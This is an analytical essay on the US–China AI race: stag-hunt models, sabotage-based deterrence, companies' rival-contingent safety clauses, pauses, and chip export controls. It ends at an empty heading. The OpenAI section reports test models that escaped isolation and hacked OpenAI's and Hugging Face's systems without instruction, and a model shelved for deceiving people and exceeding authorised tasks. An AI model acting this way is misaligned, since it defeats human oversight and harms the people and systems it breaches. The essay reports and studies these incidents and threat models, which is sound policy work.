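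Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite AI researchers' warnings in 2023 and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. Little can be inferred from this evidence about the two people whose views matter most. Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026 and talked about joint guardrails in November, and nobody can convert either remark into a value of C.

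### The Manhattan Trap

The case for an American superintelligence project usually rests on two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, which would require it to arrive suddenly and be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are rational, understand the stakes and care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both premises for the sake of argument, and argue that anyone who believes them should expect a race to go badly even for the country in front.

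The race could start a war. A government that expected a rival's AI project to make its nuclear deterrent useless would have a reason to attack the project before it finished, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres. An American project could avoid this if China did not understand the stakes, but then China would not be racing. The project could try to stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. The remaining possibility is that China expects to win and so sees no need to attack, but that would require a very close race, in which America had no spare time for safety.

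The race could also end in loss of control. An AI that could overwhelm China's armed forces could also overwhelm America's. For one project to get that far ahead of every other, its AI's abilities would have to grow extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling them.

If the Americans did keep control, whoever ran the project would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country as over China. An official or executive in that position could carry out a coup, or ignore Congress and the courts. Katzke and Futerman consider this a threat to the liberal democracy that the project is supposed to protect.

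They conclude that the situation is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Holding back is then the better choice unless the chance that the other country races is above about 89 percent. They therefore think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

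The main objection is that the two premises do not produce these payoffs. A rational government that cares only about survival could still want to race if it trusted its own engineers. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is 90 percent sure it could control superintelligence, so building it carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad, so it decides to build. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent, a far stricter requirement than 89 percent.

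The argument therefore works best on someone who already thinks control is difficult. It is less effective against an optimist like Leopold Aschenbrenner, who believes in the decisive advantage but also thinks a country with a good lead can make superintelligence safe. The argument still leaves him with the problem of a Chinese attack.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat of attack could keep the peace. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

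"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival whether or not the rival controlled the system. Other countries would therefore sabotage any project that came close, and since sabotage is fairly easy, nobody would expect such a project to succeed. The saboteurs could begin with spying, then bribe insiders or quietly corrupt a training run. If this failed, they could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power and cooling and, as a last resort, bomb it. Putting the data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

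Hendrycks and colleagues say that this is already the default situation, although governments would need to maintain it. They propose that each side make clear what it would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could check whether the other was complying. But their proposal also works much better with inspections, so it shares part of the weakness they see in a treaty.

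Critics mostly doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A RAND analyst writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it "just isn't credible", because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, particularly while many politicians consider superintelligence science fiction. They add that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

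The comparison with nuclear weapons has other weaknesses. As Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a nuclear attack is a clear red line. AI development has no equivalent moment, since each model is only somewhat better than the one before. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the proposal assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal allows. The evidence on Chinese models supports this. DeepSeek and the American government disagreed by six months about how far behind V4 Pro was, even though anyone could download and test the model.

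Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect sabotage to become harder over time as important projects improve their defences, perhaps with AI that finds and repairs security flaws. If this left missiles as the only option, a state that misjudged what a data centre was doing could start a war. More efficient training methods could eventually remove the need for large data centres, which are the obvious targets.

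*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the view that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. That is plausible, but a rival's willingness to act deters a government only if the government believes in advance that its project would fail. Covert sabotage is poorly suited to creating this belief, because training runs often go wrong anyway and the victim may blame a software bug and try again. The threat could well delay superintelligence, but it is a weak reason to expect countries to stop trying to build it.

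### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers of an AI race: a country can lose the race, the race can lead to war, and humans can lose control of the winner's AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is new, and they consider it the worst because it would harm every country. Their argument assumes that racing takes time and money away from safety, and that superintelligence and a decisive advantage are possible, rather than certain as Katzke and Futerman assume.

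There is some evidence that experts take loss of control seriously. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race is also expected to worsen tensions over Taiwan because of its chip industry.

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AI would neutralise nuclear weapons and thinks countermeasures could protect an arsenal even from superintelligence. He also doubts that anyone can plan for a superintelligence, which is by definition beyond human understanding. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine, as viruses once were, is not necessarily unlikely. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the risk, but it gives no way to estimate how large the risk is.

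A more serious difficulty is that two of the three dangers, war and losing control, are reasons to slow down, while the third, losing to China, is a reason to hurry if China is racing. Rendall and colleagues can recommend caution because they doubt that China is racing yet. If China did start to race, their argument would still show the danger, but it would no longer show that slowing down was safer for the United States.

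One of their recommendations avoids this problem. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country that discovers how to keep advanced AI under control could share the method in the same way, because it would not benefit from its rivals losing control of their AI. It could do so without an agreement, even during a race.

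### Testing the assumptions

All of these arguments simplify, and some of the simplifications affect the conclusions more than others.

The idea of a single winner is probably the most important. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To win, a country would have to get far ahead and stay there, although its rivals could steal its models. They put AI companies in 2025 at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop a determined attack by a major state. An intelligence explosion could still create a large gap quickly, but it would also increase the chance that nobody controls the result, in which case no country would have won.

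Without a decisive winner, the race continues after the leader finishes. Suppose the leader builds superintelligence with a 90 percent chance of being safe, and the runner-up follows a few months later with a 50 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both systems are safe is only 45 percent. The leader's caution protects the world only if the leader can also stop the runner-up or help it be more careful. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their model.

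Each country also contains many players with different interests. A president may want results before the next election, even if a slower programme would be better for the country. American companies compete with each other while their government competes with China, and the people who would gain most from winning are not the ones who would bear most of the risk. A large number of independent decision-makers is itself a danger, because a system that ten careful companies judge too risky will still be built if an eleventh disagrees. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

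The models also treat disaster as equally bad for everyone. This is reasonable for human extinction, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list other catastrophes, including deliberate misuse of AI that does exactly what its owner wants. Misused AI might do most of its damage abroad. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower might value its own failure at 0.5 instead of 0 because other people would suffer most of the harm. It would then gamble whenever it could overtake, and the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. But a government that expected an accident to hit its own people first would have a selfish reason to be careful, whatever its rivals did.

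The leader in the 2013 model uses its whole lead for safety, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more to it than winning narrowly. Aschenbrenner hoped for something similar when he wrote that America could "cash in" part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this requires a government that makes safety an important goal, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. A company may also prefer to use its lead to earn revenue or to get further ahead. The formula therefore gives the most safety a leader can adopt and still win, and actual leaders may adopt much less.

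## How rivalry affects decisions inside AI companies

An AI company that holds a model back risks losing customers to domestic rivals, letting foreign companies catch up, prompting investors to sell their shares, and leading its government to choose a more willing supplier. Executives tend to call all of these pressures "competition", and in Washington they often describe them as competition with China. But the four pressures push companies towards different decisions, so what they did in 2026 gives some indication of which pressure they felt most.

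### Who is close enough to matter

The closest competitor of each leading American AI company is another American company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In January 2026 he said that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" with business customers to a Chinese competitor, according to *Dario Amodei at Davos* (TBPN Digest, 2026). A chief executive has reasons to say this, and the claim leaves out developers who download a Chinese model without seeking a deal with Anthropic. But if it is roughly true, Anthropic's sales staff have little reason to think about Chinese competitors.

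Investors add to the domestic pressure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a few companies in an outright race for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic was winning it while preparing to sell shares to the public. The company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that it then raised $81 billion on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record. Shareholders who invested for that kind of growth will notice if a product is late.

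Government pressure can lead AI companies to strengthen their safeguards or to weaken them. The Trump administration temporarily banned two Anthropic models in June 2026 because it thought their safeguards were too weak. In February, however, the Pentagon had wanted fewer restrictions, and it blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the armed forces use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Frontier Voices' *Competition*, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he shared Anthropic's red lines, then signed his own deal with the Pentagon the same week, on terms the department had refused to offer Anthropic. OpenAI may therefore have kept some limits, but the Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had another American supplier.

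### OpenAI slows down twice

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models with some safeguards switched off. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the library of open models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. On 18 August the company announced changes to its safety practices, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

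OpenAI had no agreement with Anthropic, Google or any Chinese company when it paused training. So a company can restrain itself unilaterally under rivalry, at least after a frightening and public failure. The pause covered training, however, and OpenAI went on preparing a finished model for sale. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, which requires stronger safeguards. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. By then, Altman was telling his staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival companies.

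Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

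Competitors were close behind, so shelving the model hurt OpenAI commercially, though probably not much. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and businesses might have refused to give it access to their files. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a few weeks of sales when a fault is obvious in testing. A model that worked very well for customers but carried a hidden 5 percent risk of disaster would test its restraint much more.

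### Computing power and staff

Safety work uses resources that could otherwise produce better models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. If that applied to everything its agents do, chips that used to complete 120 tasks in a day would now complete 100. A rival that skipped the monitoring would still complete 120 with the same chips, which is the trade-off between safety and speed in the simple race models. OpenAI accepted this overhead in the same weeks that it was turning away subscribers for lack of chips.

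Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to safety work such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The move took people away from advancing the frontier, so it signals a stronger commitment to safety than hiring 100 new safety researchers would have.

Outsiders find it hard to check claims about what happens inside AI companies. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI denies this and says that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganisation that a company considers an improvement can look like a cut to outsiders. Neither account gives the number of people who do the work now compared with before, which would settle the question.

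### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Frontier AI companies publish frameworks that say which capabilities they consider dangerous and which safeguards those capabilities will require. Some let a company relax its requirements if a competitor is less careful. These clauses are the most direct written evidence of how rivalry affects safety.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. OpenAI was still applying this framework in September 2026, although it had said in August that it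 was rewriting it.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 the company went further and removed its binding commitment to pause training if capabilities outran its safety controls. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* describes the replacement as nonbinding. That month, TIME reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral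 commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar protocols. This is the loosest of the three clauses because it sets no conditions for backing out and does not commit the company to telling the public if it does.

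There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing the same help, and it loses customers to its careless competitor. But this argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because each additional system that escapes its developers' control adds a new danger, even if others have already escaped.

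None of the clauses mentions a country, so a Chinese company could trigger them by publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, whose safeguards users could remove. Kimi K3 was probably not such a model, given its weak results in the American and British hacking tests. If OpenAI relaxed its rules because of a Chinese release, its clause would require it to say so. That disclosure would be unusually good evidence that Chinese competition had lowered American safety standards.

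### Protection against theft

Chinese rivals affect American companies' decisions most clearly in security. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run, so a theft can immediately erase a lead of six to 12 months. American competitors are a smaller threat, because they could not easily explain where a stolen model came from and its owner could sue.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by organisations based in China or other restricted regions. Testifying to a US Senate committee for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that no other frontier company had done this. The decision fits the position Anthropic takes in a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Competition among American companies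 cannot explain the decision, because it gave up paying customers whom OpenAI and Google could then serve.

Better security can also slow a company down, because researchers work faster when they can copy weights between machines and run experiments without asking permission. Fear of China can therefore give an American company a reason to take more time, as well as a reason to hurry.

### The employees' statement

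On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI deliberately.

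Amodei, Kaplan, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement. They have more influence over the speed of AI development than almost anyone else, yet they said that none of them could slow it down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped word the statement and that Altman had discussed pacing with White House officials.

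According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories wanted only help to build tools for slowing down if that became necessary, and did not offer to slow down at once. A sceptic could also say that the phrase "each company" suits the people who run the companies, because it presents their choice as something forced on them. OpenAI paused training three weeks later, which suggests that the pressure was less absolute than the statement implied.

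The statement does not distinguish between pressure from domestic rivals and pressure from abroad, and its signatories seem to have differed on this point. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only if it is international. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, even before the US government got involved.

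### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a group of agents had pursued a goal that nobody gave them. He thought that a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

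In his plan, outside scrutiny would come from embedded evaluators, experts with roughly an employee's access who can check whether a company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this first step alone. The second step is coordination among companies in democracies, which would need government support because some forms of it are legally difficult. The third is talks with authoritarian governments. This order suggests he does not think Chinese competition makes any American slowdown futile, since someone who did would have had to start with the third step.

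*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from OpenAI, explains that the company began its own embedded assessments on 16 November with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic's example may have encouraged it to do so. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way it works. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. But the White House had also recommended embedded evaluators to the industry in the meantime, and OpenAI had a reputation to repair after an incident, so the timing is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence.

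Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

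### Six weeks, or two to three days

The second essay, dated 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that the delay was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights, that no incident had caused it, and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race this close.

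Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models, and when pretraining starts in January, it will benefit from what they have learned.

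A less conspicuous promise by Anthropic could matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on capabilities. Lifland's group estimates that if a company did this with every model while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The delays add up because each generation of models helps build the next. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but the comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the dates.

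Anthropic's training delay was real and set the company back by weeks against its competitors, but it did very little to slow AI overall. Even the setback is uncertain. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

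Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the share sale, so the prospect of disappointed shareholders did not prevent it. But the company already had the money by then, and announcing the delay before the sale would have been much riskier.

A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, tried to explain why Anthropic slows down a little but refuses to stop. Suppose its leaders think that superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If a rival would certainly take Anthropic's place, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. But OpenAI's leaders may think the same about their own company. Each company would then keep going to protect the world from the other, even without competition from China.

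### OpenAI's proposed limits

Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each step up in ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman and Brockman also said that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* looks at AI development from commercial, national and human points of view. It welcomes commercial competition because this drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, and notes that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

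A limit needs a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p<sub>i</sub> to the word that actually comes next at each of N places, then

perplexity = e<sup>−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)/N</sup>.

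A model that always gives the right word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity on some agreed set of texts. Anyone could measure the perplexity of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, but measuring the closed American models would require their owners' cooperation.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that companies would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks and can make it much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

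The exchange is encouraging in one respect, because two direct competitors discussed in public how to restrain themselves and one of them disclosed data. But the proposal to stop if everyone else stops binds nobody and requires no sacrifice until others accept it. OpenAI gave something up when it paused earlier.

### What Chinese developers have to worry about

The same four pressures apply in China, but their relative strength differs. Anthropic does not sell its models there, and China has more than a dozen domestic model families, so a Chinese company's closest competitors at home are also Chinese. These companies compete heavily on price. After DeepSeek released a cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent within weeks, and Baidu made two of its models free. Companies with such thin margins have little money for tests that customers never see.

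Scarce chips and limited capital make this worse. Even Alibaba plans to invest only a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's chips will provide 4 percent of the computing capacity of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Monitoring like OpenAI's would take the same share of a much smaller supply of computing power. A chip shortage can also delay a dangerous model, as it delayed ordinary Chinese releases in late 2026, but the delay ends when the chips arrive, whether or not the developer has made the model safer.

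Efficiency and open weights are both partly responses to a shortage of chips. A developer that needs less computing for each answer can charge less, and one that publishes its weights lets customers supply their own chips. Publishing weights also wins users abroad who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese server. But the developer loses most ways to restrain a model once its weights are public, so Moonshot has to get the safeguards right before it releases a model like Kimi K3.

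State requirements such as China's security assessments and algorithm registration take time, but a company that complies doesn't fall behind domestic rivals, because they all face the same rules. Amodei and Altman are asking the US government for rules that work this way. The Chinese rules mainly concern the content that models produce for users, so they give companies little reason to test for loss of control. However, the Chinese government could use its existing system to require such tests across the whole industry at once.

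### Excuse or real constraint

One reading is that China is mainly an excuse for racing. American companies are within a few months of each other and compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and Amodei blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom. After Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, some American analysts declared that China had caught up. Within five weeks OpenAI had paused frontier training, whereas a company that feared Beijing above all would have kept going. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination.

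The other reading is that a domestic slowdown would fail without China. Bauschard himself accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues. Lifland also thinks China's cooperation matters, but unlike the hawks he wants to slow down. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the Chinese government were determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

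The two readings can be reconciled because they concern slowdowns of different lengths. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese companies, but half of a three-month lead over an American one. American rivals are therefore the main obstacle to a delay of weeks. If a law or an agreement removed that obstacle, American companies could slow down together for several months before competition from China became the limit. Amodei holds a similar position, which Mowshowitz summarises as the view that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

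Companies' responses to a bill that slows all American developers but not Chinese ones could give better evidence of how much each source of competition affects their decisions. A company that mainly fears its American rivals should support the bill, and one that mainly fears China should oppose it. Amodei has said he wants a law of roughly this kind, and OpenAI favours government measures combined with collective action, but companies can support a principle much more easily than a bill that is about to pass.

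Testing records would reveal more than statements. If companies cut their tests short after an American rival's release but not after a Chinese one, that would be strong evidence that American rivals influence their testing more. Embedded evaluators could collect this information, since they can see planned release dates and any changes to them. The timing of Anthropic's delay is consistent with concern about either China or OpenAI. Chinese models were falling further behind on at least one index, and OpenAI had lost time to its own safety problems that autumn, so a company worried about either would have been under less pressure to release.

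Whether a domestic slowdown would fail also depends on how much Chinese progress relies on copying American models, since Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. A delay that moves the frontier by two or three days is too short to show this effect.

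## Chip export controls and their effects

The speed at which Chinese AI companies can advance partly determines how long American companies could slow down together. The US government tries to hold Chinese companies back mainly through export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines abroad. Supporters say the controls allow more time for safety work, while critics say they make the Chinese government less willing to join any agreement to slow down.

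### How a limit on chips limits AI

A company that wants to sell a restricted chip to a Chinese customer must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to applications for the most powerful chips, meaning it normally refuses them, and decides case by case for some weaker chips. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most American-designed AI chips.

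BIS sorts chips mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

The formula includes bits because a chip can do more operations per second when each one is less precise. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The effect of a chip shortage on training is easy to calculate:

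training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice).

Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, takes about 29 days on 100,000 H200 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. With 10,000 chips it takes about 290 days, and by then the developer's competitors will have moved on to newer models. The developer could train a smaller model or find a more efficient method. But it also needs chips to run experiments and answer customers' questions, so a shortage would continue to limit its work after training ends.

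Limits on chips would achieve little if China could easily make its own, so the United States also restricts chipmaking machines. The most important is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints very fine circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells it, and China cannot legally buy it. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on more machines and on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it running without long waits.

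### From the 2022 rule to the H200 licences

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales to China of chips that have a TPP of 4,800 or more and fast links to other chips, along with machines for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | New thresholds catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned with slower links |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, more machines and many more Chinese companies |
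| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Framework |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration bans Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, but reverses the ban in July |
| May 2025 | The administration says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework |
| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of H200 sales |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips and formally rescinds most of the Framework |

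The AI Diffusion Framework, the most ambitious of these rules, would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security also used it to control the weights of certain advanced closed models. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped it without saying clearly what would replace it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period in which companies could not tell which parts of the older guidance still applied.

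On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It opened case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, although its TPP is more than six times that of the H20, which the same administration had banned nine months earlier. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

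The seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for chips because of the export. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States. The cap on H200s will therefore stop rising once American customers switch to newer chips.

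Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump said the US government would receive 25 percent of the money from the sales (Roll Call, 2026). A House committee responded by voting 42–2 for a bill to tighten chip licensing. The bill would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years and let Congress review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

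### Data centres outside China

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them, for example by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia. It can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that selling advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent requires a licence, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without licences. Officials in the Trump administration disagreed about whether the gap had existed.

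The rule on renting came into force on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster explain, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s, which would take more than ten years to complete the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run at 40 percent of their top speed. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, but a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres.

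The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. It exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the main effects have yet to appear.

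The Bureau of Industry and Security states in an unusual press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays a CNN report, describes a divided administration in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick earlier that month. Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

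### Effects on Chinese computing power

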